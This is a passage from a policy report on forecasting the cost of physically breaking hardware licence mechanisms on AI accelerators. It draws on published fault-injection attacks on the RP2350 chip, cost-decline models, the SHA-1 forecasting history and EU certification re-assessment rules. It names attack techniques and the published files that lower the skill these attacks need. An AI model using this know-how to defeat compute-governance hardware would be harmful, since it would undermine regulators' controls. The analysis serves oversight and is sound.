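The RP2350's hours and dollar figures do not transfer directly to an accelerator. The chip is 5.5 mm², while a large accelerator is about 800 mm², and its features date from the 40 nm generation. It runs at 150 MHz, and attackers can read its start-up code online. IOActive learned the memory's layout by writing test patterns into blank chips, which the buyer of an accelerator may not be able to do. An RP2350 ruined by mistake also costs only $1 to replace.

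However, some of the findings may apply to other chips. The antifuse memory is a standard block from the design company Synopsys. In a conference talk abstract, Zonenberg (2025) considers it highly likely that every chip with this family of blocks on TSMC's 40 nm process has the same weakness. Zonenberg also expects the method to work on other antifuse memories, but the team had not tested other suppliers or manufacturing generations. If an accelerator keeps licence keys in antifuses, an estimator could at least find out which memory block it uses and look for published attacks on it.

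Plin's attack exploited a design mistake that a governance mechanism could easily repeat. The RP2350 stores eight copies of the setting that disables debugging, so changing one copy has no effect. But Plin attacked a single unprotected register that can override the setting while the chip runs. A licence check could have the same gap if it verifies a well-protected licence and then stores the result in one unprotected bit.

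Accelerator code probably has small weaknesses too. Muench's attack worked because of an unlucky order of instructions, which Keysight writes is not uncommon. In Keysight's simulations, 20 lines of code often contain about 20 places where a fault would help an attacker. An accelerator's firmware is much longer, so it may have more such places, though they may be harder to find without the source code.

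### How publication lowers the skill needed

The researchers who found the five attacks published much of their work. *USENIX WOOT'25 Artifact Appendix* (Muench and colleagues, 2025) links to proof-of-concept files for all five. Courdesses, blogging as courk, published manufacturing files for the laser bench in *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget* (2025). Zonenberg and colleagues released their map of the memory, reasoning that the three days it had taken them to make it would not stop a real attacker. Muench and Thomas Roth of Hextree explained two of the attacks in detail in a public CCC talk, *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches*.

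Finding Cullen's attack took reverse engineering under an optical microscope and a search through data sheets and patents. Hextree has since given away a training board that exposes the relevant power line, so that others can recreate the attack (Hextree's *The RP2350 Hacking Challenge*). If identification once took an expert more than a month and now takes a proficient attacker under a week, its score for time and expertise falls from 10 points to 4.

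Attackers still need some skill. Muench and colleagues warn that Cullen's and Courdesses's attacks both require irreversible physical changes to the chip. An attacker can practise these changes on a few dollars' worth of RP2350s, but practising on accelerators would be very expensive.

Some attacks may become products that take almost no skill to use. Keysight thinks someone could build the voltage attacks into a modchip, a small circuit board that a user attaches to a device and that typically costs less than $100. Designing the modchip would still take an expert, but the buyer would mostly need to know how to install it. The first sale of such a product would matter far more for a governance mechanism than a change in the price of oscilloscopes.

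Automated searches also reduce the skill an attacker needs. Fault injection takes a lot of trial and error with the position, strength and timing of the pulse, and experienced people are better at guessing where to start. Santhosh and colleagues propose replacing much of this work with scripted scans that classify every fault and log the settings that caused it. They piloted this on three boards and make no claims about how reliably it finds weaknesses. Liu and colleagues describe tools that go further, such as machine learning that searches for clock-glitch settings. Another example is an automated electromagnetic probe that finds its position with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines its best guesses.

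### Which labour AI replaces

AI can shorten the analysis in an attack much more easily than the laboratory work. Analysis includes reading firmware, choosing a target, writing scripts and interpreting measurements. Laboratory work includes opening and polishing chips, aligning probes and operating microscopes.

AUTOCRYPT, a vehicle-security company, offers a recent example of AI agents helping with analysis. According to AUTOCRYPT (2026), its team beat 83 others in a car-hacking contest at DEF CON in August 2026, solving every challenge in 25 of the 50 hours allowed. Several AI agents searched for weaknesses in parallel, while the human researchers reviewed the findings and decided what to do next. The company sells security services. It doesn't say how long its team would have taken without the agents, so there is no way to calculate how many hours they saved. The team came third the year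 before, but other things may have changed too.

Machine learning now also does part of the work of interpreting measurements, as in *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks*. The attack requires training on keys that the researchers choose, so it can't be trained to read keys in write-once memory, which can't be changed repeatedly. Keys decrypted with the help of that memory are still exposed, because the chip eventually holds them in ordinary registers. A governance mechanism with one fixed, write-once key would therefore resist this particular attack better than one that loads new keys with each update.

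IOActive's experience shows why laboratory work is harder to speed up. In one test, IOActive polished a chip with an argon ion beam, which left an excellent surface but set every bit in the memory to 1. An AI model might have suggested a gentler method, but someone would still have had to try it on a real chip. Plin's 55 hours of exposures depended on how much light the chip gave off, so faster analysis might have reduced the number of comparisons but wouldn't have shortened each exposure.

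Some attack work is moving from the laboratory to software. Simulation lets an attacker look for useful faults before touching the chip. For its second contest, Raspberry Pi supplied an emulator, a program that imitates the chip, so that people without measuring equipment could develop attacks. AI agents are well suited to this software work if the attacker has the chip's firmware. Accelerator makers often keep their firmware secret or encrypted, so a leak would help an attacker with AI agents more than one without them.

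The imaginary accelerator from the start of the report shows how much the split between analysis and laboratory hours matters. Its first break cost $600,000, including 2,000 hours of labour. The table assumes that AI agents cut the human hours spent on analysis by 90% and leave the laboratory hours unchanged. It ignores the cost of running the agents.

| | Mostly analysis | Mostly laboratory work |
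|---|---|---|
| Analysis / laboratory hours before | 1,400 / 600 | 600 / 1,400 |
| Analysis / laboratory hours after | 140 / 600 | 60 / 1,400 |
| Labour cost after | $74,000 | $146,000 |
| Cost of the first break after | $474,000 | $546,000 |
| Fall in the cost of the first break | 21% | 9% |

The effect on time is larger than the effect on cost. One engineer working 2,000 hours a year would finish in about four and a half months in the left-hand case, or nearly nine in the right-hand case, instead of a year. The cost of each additional chip would barely change, because most of the five hours it takes are probably laboratory work.

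The largest saving may come from ruining fewer accelerators. If better simulation meant the attacker ruined five instead of ten, that would save $150,000, more than the labour saving in either column. An estimate that treats AI only as cheaper labour would leave this out.

### What to log each year

Once a year, someone should search for new work on the chip and update the baseline's figures for hours, skill, samples and AI use. These details are the most useful additions:

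- New publications on the same chip family and on parts that it shares with other chips, such as a memory block or a security controller. IOActive's paper matters to any chip with the same antifuse memory, although its test subject was the RP2350.
- Chip revision. An attack on the original RP2350 may fail on the A4, and an old estimate may apply to only one of them.
- Split of the reported hours into analysis, laboratory work and time when a machine ran by itself. If the source gives only a phrase such as "multi-month", it is better to copy the phrase than to invent a number.
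- Help that the attackers had. A job title is a poor guide to the skill needed, as Plin's internship shows.
- Whether the attack worked on a second copy of the chip.
- Files, training boards, courses and modchips that others can now get, with the date when each became available.
- Tasks that AI did, and the model used.
- Partial results and failed attempts. In the second contest, Raspberry Pi's own tests could distinguish a key of all zeros from one of all ones, but could not narrow down a real key by much. A later attack may start from a leak like that. For an unclaimed prize, the amount and the duration belong in the log too.

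## Calculating how fast an estimate falls

Price records and logs of published attacks cover only the past, so a regulator deciding today whether a chip's protection will last also needs an estimate of what breaking it will cost in later years. The calculation below reduces each part of the cost at its own rate, then accounts for the chance that someone finds a much cheaper attack.

### The steady decline

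Let E, L and S be the costs of equipment, labour and samples on the baseline date, and t the number of years since then. If equipment halves in price every h years, while labour and samples fall by fixed fractions a and b each year, the cost of the first break is

C(t) = E × 2^(−t/h) + L × (1 − a)^t + S × (1 − b)^t

The formula omits the cost of access and information, the fourth term of the earlier sum. That cost tends to disappear all at once when a document leaks, so it fits better with the sudden changes discussed below.

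Suppose the first break of an imaginary accelerator costs $2.0 million at the baseline. All the numbers are invented. Equipment accounts for $600,000, which halves every 3 years. Labour accounts for $1,200,000, which falls 10% a year, and samples account for $200,000, which falls 25% a year. The table rounds to the nearest $1,000.

| Year | Equipment | Labour | Samples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
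| 0 | $600,000 | $1,200,000 | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 2 | $378,000 | $972,000 | $113,000 | $1,462,000 |
| 4 | $238,000 | $787,000 | $63,000 | $1,089,000 |
| 5 | $189,000 | $709,000 | $47,000 | $945,000 |
| 6 | $150,000 | $638,000 | $36,000 | $823,000 |

The total cost falls by 59% in six years, so an estimate that tracked only equipment, which falls by 75%, would overstate the decline. The total also falls more slowly over time, taking about 4.6 years to halve and about 5.2 years to halve again, because labour, the cost that falls slowest, grows from 60% of the total to 77%.

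When wages are rising, labour cost falls more slowly than hours. If wages rise 3% a year, hours must fall by almost 13% a year for labour cost to fall by 10% a year.

### Adding step changes

A step change is a sudden fall in cost caused by a new method or tool. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a step change that divides the total cost by ten. The chance of at least one within six years is 1 − 0.9^6, or 47%. After one step change, the cost at year 6 is about $82,000 instead of $823,000.

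| Step changes by year 6 | Chance | Cost of the first break |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | $823,000 |
| One | 35% | $82,000 |
| Two or more | 11% | $8,000 or less |

The average over all these cases is about $468,000, which is not the cost in any of them. The median is also a poor summary. It falls from $823,000 at year 6 to about $72,000 at year 7, because a step change is more likely than not to have happened by then. An estimator who published only the median would seem to have found a sudden collapse in year 7, even though the assumptions had not changed.

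A tenfold cut in the total is a strong assumption, since most new methods reduce some costs more than others. If a new tool made only the equipment ten times cheaper, the year-6 total would fall from $823,000 to $688,000. If a new method cut only the labour cost by 90%, the total would fall to $249,000. To cut the total tenfold, an advance has to save on tools, hours and ruined chips together. Publishing a complete, working attack can do that. For example, SecurityWeek reports that the *TEE.fail* researchers released the schematics of their device.

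### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows the total at year 6, without a step change, when one rate changes at a time. The last column assumes that equipment costs halve every 18 months, labour costs fall by 20% a year and sample costs fall by 50% a year.

| Input | No fall at all | As in the example | Roughly twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $1.27 million | $0.82 million | $0.71 million |
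| Labour | $1.39 million | $0.82 million | $0.50 million |
| Samples | $0.99 million | $0.82 million | $0.79 million |

Labour has the largest effect and is also the input with the least data. Samples have little effect because they make up only a tenth of the starting cost.

The step-change assumptions matter more than all three rates. Raising the yearly chance of a step change from 5% to 20% raises the probability of at least one in six years from 26% to 74%. The year-6 figure is $274,000 if the step divides the cost by 3, and $8,000 if it divides the cost by 100.

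A single projected figure leaves out all of this. An estimate for the imaginary chip made in December 2026 should put the cost of the first break at about $2.0 million at that time, and at $0.5 million to $1.4 million in December 2032 if nobody finds a much cheaper method. If somebody does, which is about as likely as not, the 2032 cost will be perhaps a tenth of that. Readers who disagree with the 10% figure can substitute their own, and in 2029 they can check whether equipment prices have followed the assumed path.

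### Where the rates could come from

The best source for the equipment rate is the estimator's own price record for the tools in the baseline. The records in earlier sections suggest that a 3-year halving time is too short for many tools. The cheapest glitching kits have barely changed in price for 12 years, and the price of ion-beam time may take 25 years or more to halve.

As a second check, *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compiles yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer. Halving every 3 years means a fall of 21% a year, and only five of the 66 fell faster than that: transistors, memory chips, hard drives, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Solar modules fell about 10% a year, and many industrial chemicals fell between 2% and 10%. Thirteen technologies had no statistically significant fall, and nuclear electricity became more expensive.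 The sample did not include attack tools, but an ion-beam machine probably has more in common with industrial equipment than with memory chips. If the equipment in the example fell by only 5% a year, the year-6 total would be $1.11 million.

Farmer and Lafond also measured how wrong such forecasts tend to be. They pretended to stand at past dates, forecast later costs from the data available then, and compared the results with what happened. In their basic model, the typical error in the logarithm of the cost is

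K × √[ (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m) ]

where m is the number of past yearly changes behind the forecast, τ is the number of years ahead, and K measures how much the cost jumps around from year to year. K tends to be larger for technologies that improve faster. Their fitted line gives about 0.2 for a cost that halves every 3 years.

A six-year forecast based on five past price changes is typically off by a factor of about 2.7. The $150,000 for equipment at year 6 could easily turn out to be $55,000 or $410,000, which would put the total between $0.73 million and $1.08 million. Twenty past changes would reduce the factor to about 1.8, but few attack tools have a price history that long. Counting how many machines manufacturers have sold would help little, because forecasts from cumulative production only slightly outperform forecasts from time alone, according to *How well do experience curves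 predict technological progress?* (2017).

Labour has no comparable price series, but the prices of commercial services that extract data from chips could provide one. Skorobogatov noted in 2009 that firms in the Far East offered such services for under $100 for some chips, mainly microcontrollers and secure memories. These prices include wages, equipment and the cost of failed attempts, so quotations from two dates for the same chip would show how fast the whole cost changes. Nobody seems to offer such a service for accelerators, so the estimator would have to use the rate for simpler chips.

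The estimator can count past step changes to estimate how often they happen. Skorobogatov listed several that surprised or worried the industry: power analysis in the late 1990s, optical fault injection in 2002, the discovery in 2012 of a hidden test interface that could override the protection on a supposedly secure chip, and the imaging of flash memory with an electron microscope in 2016. That is four in about 18 years, or a 22% chance each year of a step change somewhere in the field. If half of them applied to any particular chip, the chance for that chip would be about 11%. The list was illustrative and is certainly incomplete, so it supports 10% only as an order of magnitude.

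The yearly chance of a break also seems to depend on how much attention a chip attracts, judging by the quick breaks of both RP2350 revisions. Skorobogatov argued in 2009 that a break becomes more likely the more someone could gain from it. By that reasoning, an estimate should use a higher yearly chance for a governance mechanism that controls a buyer's access to a billion dollars of computing than for a typical chip.

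### What the record of breaks leaves out

Any rate taken from published attacks inherits the biases of what people publish.

Many breaks stay secret. Skorobogatov gave several reasons: companies avoid publishing their own weaknesses, attackers publish only what is useless to them, and confidentiality agreements delay academic papers until they are out of date. This secrecy makes protections look more expensive to break than they are, and each fall in cost appears later than it happened.

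Researchers also tend to choose chips that are cheap, well documented and easy to buy, so a table of published breaks contains many microcontrollers and few data-center accelerators. The costs in such a table are probably too low for an accelerator. It is harder to say whether their rate of decline is also wrong, since a method that works on small chips may take time to work on large ones.

Finally, teams usually don't report failed attacks. Suppose ten teams each spend 1,000 hours on similar chips and two succeed. The two successful teams will each report 1,000 hours, although the ten teams spent 5,000 hours per break. An attacker who cannot tell in advance which attempt will work should plan for closer to 5,000 hours. Raspberry Pi's unclaimed second prize is a rare public record of failure, but nobody knows how many people tried for it.

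Secrecy pushes estimates up, while easy targets and missing failures push them down. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

Skorobogatov suggested in 2009 that the industry could measure "mean time before cracked", modelled on the failure times quoted for electronic equipment, though he thought it might be expensive. The measurement would have to include chips that nobody has broken. If analysts followed ten comparable chips for three years and saw three breaks, the rate would be three in 30 chip-years, or 10% a year. With so few breaks, even a careful study would leave this rate, the most important input, very uncertain. The usual 95% range runs from about 2% to 29% a year, which puts a chip's chance of being broken at least once in six years anywhere from about one in nine to more than four in five.

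### How cryptographers forecast attack costs

Cryptographers have worked with explicit models of falling attack cost for decades. Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, a paper published in 2001, calculated how long an encryption key must be to stay safe until a given year. They began with DES, an American encryption standard with a 56-bit key, and assumed that it was safe enough for business use until 1982. Breaking it by trying every key took about 500,000 Mips Years, a Mips Year being the work that one DEC VAX 11/780 computer does in a year. The effort that should count as out of reach in year y is then

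500,000 × 2^((y − 1982)/1.5) × 2^((y − 1982)/10) Mips Years

Lenstra and Verheul assumed that computing power per dollar would double every 18 months, which gives the first power of two, and that attackers' budgets would double every ten years, which gives the second. Together, these increase the computing power attackers can buy about 200-fold each decade. They added a third rate for RSA, a widely used system whose security depends on large numbers being hard to factor. Factoring methods had improved about as fast as hardware over 25 years, so they assumed that better methods would also halve the work every 18 months.

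Lenstra and Verheul tested the hardware rate against machines for breaking DES. A 1980 design, scaled down to cost $1 million, would have taken 100 days to find a key. At the assumed rate, a $1 million machine in 1993 should have needed 6 hours, and a detailed design from that year needed 3.5. For 1998, the rate implies that a $130,000 machine would take 4.6 hours, but the one that engineers built took 112 hours, about 24 times as long. Lenstra and Verheul attributed the gap to the machine's small scale, at which each doubling of the budget would have quadrupled the speed.

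They assumed that unpublished work was many years ahead of published work. According to a story they told, after Mike Wiener presented the 1993 design at a conference, someone offered him a similar machine at 85% of the price, but it was already five years old.

Lenstra and Verheul also warned that "a single bright idea" could ruin any of these forecasts. In the 1980s, a new type of attack suddenly broke a popular family of encryption systems based on the knapsack problem. Because experts disagreed about future progress against elliptic-curve systems, Lenstra and Verheul gave two key sizes for each year. For 2020, these were 161 bits if nobody found better methods and 188 bits if methods improved as fast as they had for RSA. This is similar to the dated range suggested above. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry and Bulens, 2020) offers the model as an online calculator with adjustable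 parameters.

### The SHA-1 forecast and what happened

SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. An attacker who finds a collision, two different files with the same fingerprint, may be able to swap one for the other under a valid digital signature. In 2012 Jesse Walker of Intel estimated the cost of a collision in later years, and Schneier published the calculation in *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?* (2012).

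Walker started from the best known attack, which needed about 2^60 SHA-1 operations, and divided the work by what a rented server could do in a year. Walker assumed that servers would double in speed every 18 months while rents stayed at about $350 a year, so the cost of a collision would fall by a factor of four every three years. Walker pointed out that the calculation left out graphics cards, custom chips and better attack methods, all of which would make a collision cheaper.

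The table compares the forecast with later estimates and actual costs. Figures marked with an asterisk extend Walker's rate to years the forecast did not cover.

| Year | Walker's forecast | Later estimate or result |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $2.77 million | |
| 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000 to $120,000, estimated |
| 2017 | $280,000* | $110,000, first real collision |
| 2020 | $69,000* | $11,000, estimated |
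| 2025 | $7,000* | $5,500 on bought cards, or under $12,000 rented |

The 2015 estimate, quoted in Security Affairs' *Cost of Breaking SHA-1 decreases due to a new Collision Attack*, was six to nine times lower than the forecast for that year. The researchers had used graphics cards, which are much faster than ordinary processors at this kind of attack. Schneier told Threatpost, in *Practical SHA-1 Collision Months, Not Years, Away*, "I thought I was being accurate". The 2017 figure is the rental cost of a collision by a team from Google, as given in Tom's Hardware's *New 'Shambles' Attack Against SHA-1 Shows It's Finally Time to Ditch It*.

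In *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, Leurent and Peyrin then made the attack about eleven times more efficient on the same hardware. They also carried out a harder version, a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker decides how each file begins. They estimated its cost at $45,000 but paid $75,000, because rental prices were higher at the time and they lost some time preparing the attack.

Over the next five years, the cost of finding a SHA-1 collision on rented cards hardly changed. In *How many RTX 5090 do you need to find a SHA-1 collision*, Romailler (2025) calculated that a plain collision would cost less than $12,000, about the same as in 2020. Newer cards did far more work per hour, but their hourly rent was roughly 8 to 14 times that of the older cards Leurent and Peyrin had priced. An early commenter on Walker's forecast had objected in 2012 that Amazon's rents fell much more slowly than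 computing got faster.

Leurent and Peyrin had forecast that a chosen-prefix collision would cost under $10,000 by 2025. Romailler found this just about true for someone who bought two cards at list price and paid about $5,000 for electricity. Romailler gives the time as 413 days, but the post's own figure of 5.6 card-years works out to almost three years on two cards, which also fits the electricity bill. Renting hardware to finish the attack within weeks would have cost several times the forecast.

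Walker's rate was close to correct over the full 13 years, but the costs it predicted along the way were too high by a factor of up to nine. The smooth curve missed a change of tool and an improvement in method, followed by a period of flat prices. A reader in 2012 might have expected a collision to cost $69,000 in 2020, when it could already be done for $11,000.

### Why hardware has no such curve

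The cost of breaking a cipher by computation is the number of operations times the price of each one. Cryptographers know the number of operations fairly well, and the price has fallen for decades because there is demand for cheaper computing across the whole economy. The work is also easy to split among thousands of machines, and a wrong guess doesn't destroy anything.

Nobody knows beforehand how many hours it will take to find a weak register or a gap in a mesh during a physical attack. Ten people rarely finish in a tenth of the time one person would need, and each mistake can destroy an accelerator. The market for ion-beam machines is small and depends more on chip manufacturers' needs than on attackers'. Only the analysis hours benefit from cheaper computing, so an estimator could assume that their cost falls faster than the cost of laboratory hours.

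Even in cryptography, the smooth curve covers only attacks that guess the key. Lenstra and Verheul wrote that nearly all the failures they had seen came from badly designed protocols or weak passwords rather than short keys. Physical attacks on chips resemble those failures more than they resemble key guessing, because they usually succeed by finding something the designer overlooked.

### Whether to extrapolate at all

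One could reasonably refuse to project hardware attack costs, because step changes dominate the result, their frequency is mostly guesswork, and a formula makes the guesses look precise. Lenstra and Verheul had this worry even with much better data. They left their key sizes unrounded, so a table might recommend 1,881 bits, but they agreed that such numbers suggest more precision than the method has. A projected cost of $823,000 could do harm if a ministry copied it into a regulation without the 47% that should accompany it.

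A regulator who declines to project and still relies on the 2026 figure in 2032 is in effect forecasting that every rate of change is zero, and none of the evidence supports that for the total cost. Farmer and Lafond found that past trends, despite occasional breaks, predicted costs well enough that the forecast errors followed a known pattern. They also noted that, for decades, expert forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three. Expert judgement about chips may be no better, since Raspberry Pi overrated several of its own chip's defences despite knowing the chip well.

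Walker told critics in 2012 that anyone with a better model should propose it, and that arguing without a model or data was no help. That seems right for hardware too. An explicit projection is worth making if it stays separate from the dated estimate it starts from and the estimator replaces it whenever a new price, method or break appears. For an accelerator, the projection is probably most useful for showing what to investigate. In the example, a week spent finding out whether anyone has attacked a chip with the same security block would change the answer more than a year spent refining the price of microscopes.

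## Deciding when to re-evaluate: what certification schemes do

A regulator has to decide how often to check a projected cost-to-break against new prices and new attacks. Certification schemes for smartcards, passports and the recorders in lorries have set such intervals for years. The best-known interval is the five-year life of a certificate, but it is the least informative about whether a chip still resists attack.

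### What the date on a certificate means

Common Criteria certificates used to have no expiry date, so a buyer or regulator with an old one could not tell whether the product was still suitable. Since June 2019, the countries that recognise each other's certificates have limited their validity, normally to five years.

SOG-IS's *Certificate validity* treats a certificate as technically valid only at the time of issue, because nobody can predict how attack methods will develop. SOG-IS is the agreement under which European authorities recognised each other's certificates before the EU had its own scheme. The five-year validity period is administrative and governs matters such as how long the product stays on the public list of certified products. It doesn't mean that evaluators expect the product to resist attack for five years. SOG-IS describes the period as a good balance between the needs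 of certification bodies and those of business. CCDB's *Certificate validity* (2021), which applies to Common Criteria worldwide, has almost the same wording.

After five years, the certificate moves to an archive and is no longer valid unless the product has passed a re-assessment, which adds another five years. Expiry doesn't mean the chip has become weaker, and a certificate may still be valid in its fourth year even though somebody broke the chip in its second.

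If a cost-to-break estimate for an accelerator relies on a certificate, it should therefore give the date the laboratory finished testing, which EU certification reports must include. The year in an EU certificate's number is a poor substitute because, under the European Commission's December 2025 amendment, it remains the year of the first certificate even after a renewal.

SOG-IS leaves users and "risk owners" to decide whether an ageing product is still good enough. The user of a governance mechanism may be the attacker, so the regulator has to make that decision.

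### Who watches a certified product in the EU

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) set up the EUCC, the EU's Common Criteria scheme, which has applied since February 2025. A certification body chooses how long each certificate lasts, up to five years, or longer with approval from the national cybersecurity authority.

Certificates from the older national schemes remain valid until they expire, but Eurosmart (2023) pointed out that no scheme remains to manage them. A certification body may review an old certificate and replace it with an EUCC one. Until that happens, an estimator should assume that nobody is monitoring the product.

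Three parties monitor an EUCC certificate. The holder, usually the manufacturer, must watch for vulnerabilities, including any that outside researchers publish, in the product and its known dependencies. The certification body follows complaints and vulnerability reports about products it has certified. The national authority supervises both and checks whether the certificate's assurance still holds as threats change. Every year it must sample at least 4% of certificates, chosen by a risk assessment, and it can ask the certification body to re-assess the sampled products.

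If the authority drew the 4% at random each year, a certificate would have about an 18% chance of selection during its five years. A chip that protects something valuable should be more likely to be selected, because the choice depends on risk. But most certificates will probably expire without being sampled, and for those the scheme relies mainly on the holder to report problems, even though doing so may lose it sales.

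### What happens when someone finds a flaw

When the certificate holder learns of a possible vulnerability, it has to record the vulnerability and analyse its impact. Where applicable, the analysis includes recalculating the attack potential with the scoring table described earlier. If the flaw probably affects the certificate, the holder reports to the certification body or the national authority on the flaw's impact, how close an attack is or whether one is already available, and whether a remedy exists.

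Under Common Criteria, a vulnerability is residual if only an attacker stronger than the certificate assumes could exploit it. The certificate then stands, but the holder must keep monitoring the vulnerability. If the vulnerability is not residual but can be fixed, the holder proposes a remedy and the certification body reviews the certificate. If it can't be fixed, the certificate is withdrawn.

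The ion-beam attack from the baseline section shows how a fall in equipment prices could end a certificate. The attack scores 31 points, so it is residual for a chip with the top grade, AVA_VAN.5. If a suitable machine became cheap enough, the score would fall to 27 and the attack would no longer be residual. No update can remove a weakness in the circuits, so the certification body would have to withdraw the certificate, though it could issue a new one with a narrower claim.

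It is less clear that anyone would have to redo the calculation. The regulation requires certificate holders to monitor residual vulnerabilities in case the product's operational environment changes. That environment most naturally means where and how people use the product, whereas the price of a second-hand microscope is part of what the regulation elsewhere calls the threat environment. A manufacturer could therefore reasonably argue that a fall in equipment prices does not oblige it to rescore an old attack.

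The certification body can also suspend a certificate for up to 42 days while the holder works on a remedy, and the national authority can extend the suspension to a year in total. The holder has to inform purchasers and publish the reasons, apart from sensitive details, but the certificate remains legally valid throughout. If a law required only that accelerators have "a valid certificate", it therefore seems that a chip with a serious unfixed flaw could comply for up to a year.

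After a certificate is withdrawn, its holder must stop promoting the product as certified, and ENISA publishes the new status. The holder must also register vulnerabilities in a public database, but only those that are publicly known and already remedied. A silicon flaw with no remedy appears to fall outside this duty, so the public record could list a certificate as withdrawn without giving the reason. This keeps attack details from attackers, but an outside estimator would have to ask the authority why the certificate was withdrawn.

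### Re-assessing an unchanged product

Annex IV of the regulation sets out how to test whether an unchanged product still meets its requirements. The certificate holder may ask for a review in the nine months before expiry, after a change that could affect security, or whenever it wants a fresh vulnerability assessment. The certification body may also start one for other justified reasons. No rule requires a re-assessment at a fixed point during the certificate's five years.

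The laboratory that did the previous evaluation carries out the re-assessment and reuses every result that still applies. It concentrates on the vulnerability analysis and collects new evidence that the manufacturer's development sites are still secure. It then updates its report, which the certification body reviews. Under the December 2025 amendment, if the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or replaces it with one that expires later; if it fails, the certification body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

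Using the same laboratory for a re-evaluation saves money because its staff already know the chip. But they may overlook the same thing twice, so for a governance mechanism it seems worth paying for a different laboratory at least every second time.

Re-assessments use the scoring documents in force on the day they start, which can be older than the versions experts have endorsed. The current smartcard method, for instance, became binding more than nine months after EU member states' experts had endorsed it. ENISA strongly recommends that laboratories use the newest endorsed drafts before they become binding. In *European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC)*, the association Eurosmart also asks for a more agile way to update such documents.

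A different process applies when a product changes, which matters for accelerators because their firmware changes often. A change made to fix an exploitable vulnerability normally counts as major and requires a re-evaluation, and several minor changes can together count as a major one. If the certificate covers a patching procedure, the holder can release a critical fix immediately but must send it to the laboratory within five working days.

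An entire accelerator would be hard to certify at the top two grades, because the scheme reserves them for smartcards and similar devices, hardware with protective enclosures, products under a few listed profiles, and exceptional cases that need an agreed evaluation method. However, one of the profiles that the amendment recommends for smartcards and similar devices covers a secure subsystem inside a larger chip, so a manufacturer could perhaps certify an accelerator's security block that way. The certificate would not automatically cover what happens after a licence result leaves the block, which is the sort of place where Plin found the unprotected register in the RP2350.

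### Shorter clocks

A smartcard usually combines one company's chip with another's software, so the laboratory that tests the finished card reuses the chip's test results instead of testing everything again. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024) limits this reuse to 18 months, counted from the chip's report to the submission of the full attack-test results for the finished card.

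When products build on one another, the oldest report sets the deadline for submitting results. Suppose one laboratory reports on a security block in January 2026, and another reports on its firmware in December 2026. Anyone who builds on both has to submit results by July 2027, even though the second report is then only seven months old.

The certification body can demand a re-assessment sooner if attack methods or their ratings change substantially. According to the Joint Interpretation Library's earlier *Composite product evaluation for Smart Cards and similar devices* (2018), the re-assessment is either a renewed vulnerability analysis or a statement of confirmation from the body that certified the chip. The second is much weaker, so an estimator who sees a "renewed" result should ask which it was.

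Tachographs are a closer parallel to governance mechanisms. They record lorry drivers' hours so that inspectors can enforce limits, which gives drivers a reason to tamper with the device in their cab. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) requires manufacturers to keep testing the recorders, motion sensors and driver cards they produce. The country that approved the product sets the frequency, with at most two years between tests.

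The certification body also tests whether someone with publicly available knowledge could exploit known vulnerabilities. This modest test would reveal weaknesses to a published attack that a smuggler might copy, but not to a state's private methods.

The table compares these schemes. Its entries on identity documents and tachograph cards come from Eurosmart's 2022 paper, and the recorder's 15-year life comes from EU rules reproduced by EU Monitor.

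| Scheme | Longest interval | What triggers an earlier review | Devices in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria certificate | 5 years, renewable | None fixed in the validity rules | Users decide whether to keep them |
| EUCC certificate | 5 years, or longer with approval | A vulnerability, a change, a request from the holder, or sampling | The holder stops promoting the product as certified; other laws decide about use |
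| Reuse of smartcard test results | 18 months | A major change in attack methods or ratings | Not covered, because the rule applies to new products |
| Tachographs | 2 years between tests | None fixed, but a discovered vulnerability requires action | Authorities must see that someone fixes the problem; cards expire within 5 years, recorders after 15 |
| Passports and identity cards | Certificate must be valid at issuance | As for the certificate | Usually stay in use for 10 years |
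| Driving licences with a chip | Certificate must be valid during use | As for the certificate | May stop meeting the legal requirement |

The two intervals of two years or less both concern testing, and five years is mostly an interval for paperwork. A five-year interval does less harm with smartcards because operators normally replace a card generation after three to five years, according to ENISA's scoring document. An accelerator that stays in service longer would not have that safeguard.

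### Products on sale and products in the field

Passports last longer than the certificates of the chips inside them. Eurosmart argues that the European scheme works well for products about to go on sale but poorly for those already in use. Some national laws and contracts require a valid certificate at the top grade for as long as the document is in use. As its security erodes, such a document will probably fall short at some point, and a government can't recall millions of passports quickly.

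Under EU law, a certified device can create electronic signatures with the same legal force as handwritten ones. As soon as the device loses its certification, its new signatures no longer have that force, even if nobody has attacked it. Eurosmart wants national authorities to let devices already in use keep their status if suitable safeguards are in place.

Its general proposal is to treat products still being sold differently from those already in the field. If a re-assessment finds a flaw, sales should stop. For products in the field, the issuing authority would assess the risk, restrict or change how people use them, and withdraw them only if the remaining risk was unacceptable. The tachograph regulation already works roughly like this, and Eurosmart recommends it as a model for other laws.

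To support these decisions, laboratories would write vulnerability assessment reports, a new kind of document separate from any ruling on the certificate. A permanent public archive would list expired and withdrawn certificates with their status. Eurosmart also considered a second type of certificate for products already in use but thought it would be very complicated to fit into the European scheme.

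Eurosmart advises authorities to stop buying a product as soon as its certificate expires or a re-assessment goes badly, so they need a successor ready, typically every three years. It also recommends cutting the life of identity documents from ten years to five. Its members make these products and would benefit both from lenient rules for those already in use and from more frequent replacement, though this doesn't make the technical argument wrong.

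A strong objection to softer rules for fielded devices is that they can hide a decline in the devices' resistance to attack. A second certificate, created mainly so that old products keep meeting a legal requirement, could bring back the uncertainty that expiry dates were meant to reduce. An official would see that a passport was still "certified" without knowing that the certification now gave less assurance. The authority judging the remaining risk would also have to pay for replacements, which gives it a reason to find the risk acceptable.

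The objection is strongest against the second certificate and weakest against the vulnerability assessment report, because the report would make erosion more visible. A regulator can let old chips stay in use and still publish a lower cost-to-break figure for them. It should not redefine the figure to keep the chips legal.

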